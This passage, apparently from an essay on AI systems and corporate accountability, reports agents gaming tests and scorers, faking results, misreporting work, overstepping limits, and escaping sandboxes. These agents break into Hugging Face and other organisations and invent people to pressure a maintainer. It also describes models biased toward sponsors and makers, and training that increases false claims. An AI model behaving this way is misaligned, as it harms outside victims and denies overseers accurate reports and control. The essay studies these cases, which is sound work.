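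These models were responding to a company's request, so the company would bear much of the blame. But every model received the same instructions, so the spread from 28 to 83 per cent suggests that the way a developer trains a model affects how far it will go against a user. A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these four, but failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time. In another test, 71 per cent of GPT-5.1's responses recommended a sponsor that offered predatory loans.

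Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats these experiments on twelve models and reports that a user could remove the preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones such as the loans, by adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments). But users have to suspect the steering before they can try to counter it, and when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot openly tried to persuade people, fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

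A more informative label might help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw a chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Seeing them made the chatbot less persuasive. However, the chatbot was arguing about issues, not selling products, and a company selling a product has little reason to volunteer such a label.

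### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In the advertising experiments, researchers told the models to favour sponsors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead told models to stay truthful but rewarded them for winning over an audience. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about real products, candidates or news stories. Twenty people simulated by an OpenAI model picked their favourite from each pair. El and Zou then trained each writing model to write more like the winners. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

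Another OpenAI model checked the results for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of contests against the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
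| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. These are failures of a proxy, because the simulated audience saw only the finished texts and could not penalise false details.

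The paper's summary oversimplifies the trade-off. Its figure of a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is correct, but the rise was from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two different training runs. In the run with the 6.3 per cent gain, deception rose by 5.7 per cent.

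Success did not always depend on falsehood, either. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but sold hardly any better. El and Zou also tested a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age and income. With this audience, disinformation in the election task did not change on average, but misleading sales claims still rose by 18 per cent. Populist language rose with both audiences, and El and Zou count that as a harm too, though a candidate can sincerely hold populist views.

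The experiment suggests that a company could end up with a dishonest sales model without asking for one. The seller using it would gain at the expense of buyers, who have no part in the arrangement between the seller and the AI company. The improvement in persuasion extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. But that test did not measure what happens after the sale, when a real customer whose case turns out not to be silicone can return it and leave a bad review.

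Developers can block training for some of these purposes. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no similar block on training for sales or social media.

### Models that go easy on their makers

A company also benefits if its chatbot protects its reputation. OpenAI's published rules say that its assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and xAI advertises its Grok models as truth-seeking. Finke and Casper checked whether models live up to such claims in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). They used 25 kinds of question to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

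A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore describe each score as

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the question. $\chi$ is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining variation. $\theta_c$ is the extra favour that company $c$'s models show their maker. This would be 1 if they were as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about every other company.

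The results were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, all very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba (0.004), Meta (−0.003) or Google (−0.011). On the judges' 1-to-5 scale, xAI's result amounts to about six-tenths of a point and OpenAI's to about a seventh. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for help with a bill, and recommended making no significant changes to one's relationship with Anthropic.

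No reader could detect a bias of that size from a few conversations. It could still matter because so many people, including voters and investors who are not deciding whether to use that company's chatbot, ask the same few models about the news. The researchers tested publicly available models but wrote the questions themselves. In a few answers, Claude models appeared to treat the questions as a possible test. Alibaba's result rests on at most a dozen stories. The newest models were the least biased at all four companies with a clear effect, which could mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at detecting tests.

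Finke and Casper's experiment does not show why the bias exists. A company might introduce it deliberately. Finke and Casper cite xAI's head of engineering, who admitted that Grok had at one point been instructed to avoid sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They also note that Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about actions that could damage the company's reputation, though avoiding causing a scandal is different from playing one down. A company could also create the bias by accident, for example by training a model on documents its own employees wrote. Or a model might learn to protect its maker without anyone asking it to, because it treats the company's reputation as useful for its own aims. The company might like that result, but it would have less reason to like the model having its own aims.

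## AI systems that depart from what their developers intended

An AI system can also act in ways that its developer neither wanted nor profited from. In one OpenAI training exercise, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own with software tools) had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It was meant to work only by sending inputs to the original and checking whether its own version gave the same results. Instead, the agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and handed in the copy, which earned a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts), in which the agent wrote that there might be "a grading integrity issue", and then, "We just need solve. Fine."

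### Reward hacking in training and in tests

OpenAI meant the exercise to improve the model's programming, but a copy scored just as well, which makes this a case of reward hacking. The high score also trained the model to look for ways around a task. OpenAI later searched its records and found that complex cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to one of its research models, which led a break-in at another company in July 2026.

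OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has found. But in its technical report on the break-in, it notes that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to punish. In another training exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular date and hour as its "updated" time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator's rights over the computer and changed it. The training program rewarded the agent because it had followed its instructions exactly, although most people would want an assistant to report the problem before taking over the machine.

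Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used for this estimate has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

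To see why this matters, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the testers throw those four attempts out. The same ten attempts can therefore put the model's time horizon below that length, above it or exactly on it. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied much more than this:

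| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers reliable. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

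OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its own report on the model, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, cut off from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private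 collections of code and obtained some internal data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and took it to mean that a scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flag and received full marks.

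OpenAI puts more emphasis on a simpler motive, that of finding solutions online. The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat and that the victims had nothing to do with the test. Hugging Face was neither testing nor using these models, but it had to repair the damage.

The evidence for the break-in itself is strong, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI recorded it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and later had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings.

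The evidence about the agents' reasons is weaker. OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues beyond giving them free use of its models, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. That model had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity they were investigating. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some.

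After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's own review found six affected runs out of 141,006, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

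The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

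Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate decisions to misbehave. That agent also left public instructions that later agents found and used.

### Bad tests, excess zeal and learned habits

Flaws in the tests were partly to blame. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets may be impossible to break into in the permitted way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. AISI found that some of its instructions had led agents to wrongly conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. In Anthropic's case, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and Claude mistook the real systems it found there for part of the exercise.

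In *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) notes that the three Claude models behaved differently once they had evidence that the targets were real. An agent's mistaken belief that its target isn't real would excuse its conduct only until that evidence appeared. AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether its agents thought the people they contacted were part of a fictional scenario.

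An agent given an impossible task also doesn't have to attack anybody, since it can stop and report the problem. OpenAI's instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so. At AISI, some agents broke the rules even when they had all the information they needed to succeed within them.

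A more charitable explanation is that the agents were too eager to complete their tasks. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which resembles Wiener's image of the djinnee. AISI also concludes that its agents were basically trying to finish their assigned task.

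This fits AISI's case better than OpenAI's. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the flag and were working out how to get a dishonest answer accepted. At least 96 of the transcripts contain faked results, all of which were small tests of ways to deceive the scoring program. Such behavior shows eagerness to pass the check, but not too much eagerness to do the task being checked.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, so pursuing their own scores doesn't fully explain their behavior either. OpenAI thinks they were applying too broadly what it had trained them to do, which was to work with other agents through an official tool. A few models had also learned during training to cooperate through unofficial channels.

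That explanation treats the behaviour as a learned disposition, and other evidence supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's programming test a month before the break-in, without any hacking exercise to encourage it. In AISI's tests, under broadly similar conditions, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. This comparison is suggestive at best, because later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, and a less capable model may stay within the rules only because it can't find a way around them.

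Nobody outside OpenAI has traced the behaviour to training. OpenAI says only that rewarding such conduct "may have contributed" to it, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the question. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

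The three explanations are compatible. Badly designed tests gave the agents a reason to look for workarounds, and training had probably made them more inclined to use them. Many of OpenAI's agents seem to have had a passing score as a goal, in the sense of "goal" used here. After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board in July, agents built another within days, and when one way of fooling the scorer failed, they tried others. OpenAI did not choose that goal, but its training had sometimes rewarded it.

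### Controls that worked and controls that were off

OpenAI had several controls that might have prevented the break-in but did not use them in these tests. To measure the models' full capabilities, it switched off filters that block dangerous requests and left out the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products. When it later repeated the exercise with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also has programs that scan models' chains of thought for misbehaviour. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

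These are OpenAI's own results, and its technical report describes some of them as preliminary. The company had also improved its monitoring programs with hindsight, so they might do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. But the conclusion that ordinary safeguards help a great deal is plausible, since many agents acknowledged the limits of their task, and an instruction to respect those limits could have been enough to make them comply.

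Warnings about an AI system's behaviour help only if staff act on them. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. AISI's staff, by contrast, stopped every run within an hour of their alert on 28 July. But AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, so it had missed out-of-bounds activity that began on 25 July.

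OpenAI's response in August was more disruptive to its own work. It isolated the research model, paused some of the training of models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also began rewarding agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. This was a direct attempt to fix the proxy, because the old scoring did not reward agents for admitting that they were stuck.

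Developers also publish their own risk assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day after the agents set up the message board they used in the attack. It rates the models' capability in cybersecurity, and in biology and chemistry, as "High", but says that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That judgement concerns products with the safeguards on, and an unreleased model did about 95 per cent of the attacking, so the break-in doesn't refute it. The break-in does show that a developer can be right about its product and still run the same model dangerously in its own laboratory.

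METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the company's highest risk level for speeding up AI research. But METR mostly tested the model's capabilities, because it thinks limited ability is currently the main safeguard against a catastrophic loss of control. This kind of reassurance will weaken as models improve, unless developers also get better at making them behave as intended.

### Why test rates are not rates in ordinary use

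The frequency of misbehaviour in these incidents depends enormously on what one counts:

| What was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affected runs in Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned actions, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| OpenAI agents that joined the attack, among those already established on the message board | over 90% of 533 | over 90% |

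The last figure covers agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Most of these had got stuck and gone looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a representative sample. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

None of these percentages says how often an assistant will misbehave when somebody asks it to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet. Testers choose conditions that make trouble likely, in the way that a car maker crashes cars into walls. Let $H$ be harmful misbehaviour and $S$ a situation like the ones in these tests, with a nearly impossible task, a great deal of time to work on it and few safeguards. The rate in ordinary use is then

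$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(H \mid \text{not } S)$$

A stress test estimates only $P(H \mid S)$, the chance of misbehaviour once the situation has arisen. Suppose that chance is 8 per cent, the figure from AISI's test, and that one ordinary task in 100,000 creates such a situation. The first term is then 8 in 10 million. That would be a negligible risk for any one user, but a company whose systems handled 100 million tasks a day would cause 80 incidents daily. The frequency of such situations and the number of daily tasks are invented, because nobody has published the real figures.

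Such incidents may also occur outside testing. METR reports that OpenAI found some while monitoring its own staff's use of AI. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, one copy of a model tried to get another to hide evidence of misconduct. AISI, however, saw no clear sign of activity like its own incident outside testing.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought often showed that it had noticed features of METR's test, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. METR was somewhat reassured that this model misbehaved so openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called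 the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". METR says that an ordinary test before release cannot distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to hide it, and that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

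## What restrains corporations, and whether the same restraints work on AI

According to step 4, existing checks do not fully prevent the harm from pursuing proxies. The people a company injures can sue, its customers can leave, a scandal can ruin its brand, and its employees can refuse to carry out a plan or report it. Companies also act slowly and are often less clever than their best employees. For decades, none of this stopped the cigarette companies. Some of these checks also depend on facts about people that don't hold for AI systems, which developers can copy cheaply and run by the thousand.

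### Lawsuits, competitors and reputations

A company that cares only about money will avoid a piece of misconduct if

$$pF > G$$

where $G$ is what it would gain, $F$ is what it would have to pay if caught, and $p$ is the chance of having to pay. In the earlier example, a lie worth £100 million carried a one in ten chance of a fine, so the fine would have to exceed £1 billion to deter it. A company with only £300 million can't pay that, and limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the rest.

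Criminal law partly solves this problem by punishing individuals. An executive who expects a £1 million bonus from the lie may refuse to tell it if she also faces a one in ten chance of prison. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even if a company could profit by murdering a rival's chief executive, the employees who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefit.

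An AI system has no money of its own and cannot go to prison, so a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible. That gives developers and users a reason to prevent the harms they can foresee. Unlike a court dealing with an executive, a developer can retrain an AI system and replace every copy it controls with the new version. But retraining may teach a model to hide its misconduct, as METR warned, and it doesn't change copies that other people have downloaded.

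Competition protects customers who can see what they are getting. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in minutes, which is easier than changing banks. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice a chatbot's bias towards sponsored books, so competition would reward both faults. It also does little for people who aren't customers. And if many competing businesses run the same model, a customer who switches between them may find the same fault again.

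A bad reputation can cost a company money. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that large US companies' shares fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the exposure of an alleged fraud, though some of that fall presumably came from expected fines and corrected accounts rather than lost trust. A single AI agent has no such reputation to protect and may exist for only a few hours. Its developer has one, but it suffers only if somebody traces the agent back to the developer. When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

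### Employees who refuse or report

Companies need people to carry out their plans, and those people have interests besides profit. Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital article that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but he points out that even their staff might object to a plan that turned everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. He thinks most companies rarely act as a single agent against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders. This limits the worst a company might do, but it protects outsiders much less, because employees can sell a harmful product such as cigarettes without using it themselves.

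Employees can also report what they see. To find out how much this matters, Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, using lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They left out cases that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, since many of those were probably frivolous. For each remaining case they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the problem to light. In 64 cases it was the company itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 divide as follows:

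| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Others | about 5% |

The SEC and the auditors, whose job includes catching this kind of fraud, together exposed fewer cases than short sellers and journalists did. Employees exposed the most because they learn about misconduct in their normal work, while short sellers have to go looking for it. The shares depend on some judgement. For example, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal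 was already coming out when she became known. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. The companies settled before any verdict, almost always without admitting guilt, so some of these cases may have been gross negligence rather than fraud.

Employees who report fraud usually suffer for it. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name became public, the employee claimed that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Financial rewards help encourage employees to report despite this. Under US law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Legal protection alone seems to have done less, as the study found no effect from the whistleblower protections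 that Congress passed in 2002.

An AI workforce would change this. Suppose that each person who knows about a fraud has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If $n$ people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

With fifty people that chance is 64 per cent, but with five it is only 10 per cent. A company that replaced forty-five of the fifty with AI systems would be much less likely to have its secret exposed, unless the AI systems also reported it. Fifty copies of one model are also a poor substitute for fifty people, because if one copy finds nothing wrong with a set of accounts, the others probably won't either. Copies do vary somewhat, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them alerted a human.

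A developer could train its models to report wrongdoing, and they should be harder to intimidate than employees because they have no career to lose. However, if a model handled 100 million tasks a day and wrongly suspected a crime in one in a million, it would make 100 false accusations daily. Records of what models write as they work may be more useful. Wijk and colleagues were able to study such records from OpenAI's agents, which is more than investigators usually get from human suspects. But the company that runs the agents owns those records and decides who may see them.

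### Speed and ability

Companies are slow, which gives other people time to stop them. A hundred lawyers can review a hundred contracts about as fast as one lawyer can review one, but they can't agree on a negotiating position a hundred times as fast. Archer Daniels Midland's executives had to meet their rivals to fix prices, and the FBI recorded the meetings.

Companies also gain less from their size than one might expect. Yudkowsky agrees that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because people can divide up the work. But he thinks a company the size of Microsoft, playing the board game Go in 2010, would have done little better than its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

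Extra people help little with a task that nobody can divide. Suppose each employee writes a marketing plan, and these plans would earn £10 million on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. If the company always picks the best plan, it earns about £13.1 million on average with ten employees, £15 million with a hundred, and £16.5 million with a thousand. Even these figures are optimistic, because managers may not recognise the best plan.

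Yudkowsky may underestimate how much companies achieve without any clever strategy. A hotel-booking site can show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep whichever sells more rooms. After a few thousand such tests, it may have a page full of misleading warnings that only one room is left, though no one at the company set out to design one. This method requires the company to try things and measure the results quickly, so it would not help much with a one-time decision.

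According to Arbital, a machine far more intelligent than people would escape most of these limits. It could think much faster, improve its basic methods of reasoning, and run large numbers of copies that cooperate perfectly. Companies are surrounded by governments, rivals and trading partners as fast and clever as they are, but a machine with a large enough lead would not have to bargain with anyone. Yudkowsky concludes that the comparison misleads people in both directions. The fact that companies haven't killed everyone doesn't show that such a machine would be safe, and anyone who says that companies are the real danger must first show that the machine is harmless or very unlikely.

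He is right about the first inference, which undermines the reassuring view that AI needs only the kind of management companies get. The second demand is too strong if the claim is only that companies do more harm today, since that can be true whatever machines do later. Current AI systems also fall between his two cases. Developers can already copy them by the thousand, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together within days of making contact. But the agents cooperated imperfectly, and people were still able to stop them, though in the 2026 incidents people were often slow to notice or act.

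### Companies that no longer need people

Yudkowsky compares a machine with a company made of people, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen to companies, governments and culture if AI systems gradually replaced the people in them. The paper argues that these institutions serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because the institutions could not function without people.

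Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so companies have to attract workers and please customers, most of whom are the same people. The economic argument is that if AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages will shrink, people will have less to spend, and unions will lose the threat of a strike. An industry that many people refuse to work for because they think it does harm could staff itself with AI. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change would have a reason to go along with it.

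Kulveit and colleagues discuss refusing orders only in the case of governments, whose soldiers and police can decline to act against their fellow citizens, but the same reasoning applies to companies. If AI systems keep the accounts and run the factory, a director who wants to hide a leak needs fewer people to stay silent. This weakens Yudkowsky's contrast, because the human restraint he describes depends on people doing the company's work. A company run by AI would combine a corporation's legal powers with many of the advantages he attributes to machines.

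The economy as a whole could become less and less responsive to most people's needs even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. This change could also look like progress for some time. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last of them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics. People interpret how a technology is changing their lives, and they organise, strike and vote in response. They may do so because of what they expect AI to do, long before it does it. He compares this to a bank run, in which a rumour can bring down a healthy bank. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects serious conflict, which could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it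 or take it in an unexpected direction.

That is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people drift quietly into powerlessness. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who don't ignore resistance but ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Strikes work while employers still need people, so early resistance may stop the process, but people who wait until AI does most of the work will have much less to bargain with. Jedlička's point about expectations suggests that they may not wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

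### A corporate form for AI agents

Some legal scholars want to bring AI agents under the same kind of law as companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a user who lets an assistant improve her slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

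They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner often can't predict or supervise everything an agent does. Similarly, it would be odd if the law could punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee commits a murder.

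Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass limited permissions to other agents. Delaware currently requires a company's directors to be human, so this would take new legislation. Arbel and colleagues also think the scheme would have to be compulsory, with penalties for agents that act without a certificate and for businesses that deal with them.

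The threat of liability would work on A-corps as it does on companies. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and paying damages would leave an A-corp with less of both. Its managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and disappear.

The proposal has several weaknesses:

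- A fine deters an agent only if the agent's goal depends on the money. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the prospect of a smaller bank balance next year would probably not have stopped them.
- An owner could give an A-corp very little money, so that its victims could collect almost nothing. Ordinary companies pose the same problem. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the proposal exists because owners often can't.
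- The owner could also take all the profit out of the A-corp. The AI managers would then have little to lose, unless the owner let them keep some of it for their own goals.
- The A-corps that survived would be those that were good at keeping their money, which is the same pressure that Stross describes for companies. It favours obeying the law only where breaking it is expensive.

Arbel and colleagues answer other objections. One is that punishing an AI system makes no sense because it can't want anything. They reply that punishment requires only a goal in the behavioural sense used here, not feelings. Another is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful, and then turn on people. They reply that the law could seize its assets, and that other A-corps that profited from an orderly market would help to resist it. This reply works for an AI about as strong as the others,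 but it would fail against one with the kind of lead that Yudkowsky describes.

A-corps might also speed up the loss of human influence by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, quite possibly to a few AI developers. Governments could at least tax A-corps and share out the money, and people could still vote for stricter rules. But Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a government funded by taxes on AI would need its citizens less and have less reason to listen to them, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Whether A-corps are safe in the long run depends largely on whether voters could keep control of such a government. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

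### AI developers as corporations

For now, the most important restraints on AI systems are those on the companies that build them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Craigslist's directors lost in court partly because they had openly rejected making money for shareholders as a goal. Anthropic's directors would have a much better defence in court if they gave up profit for safety.

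The charter permits them to do this but hardly forces them to. Delaware law lets shareholders with large enough stakes sue if directors fail to balance these interests, but gives the public no such right. Experts told Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test will come when benefiting the public becomes costly.

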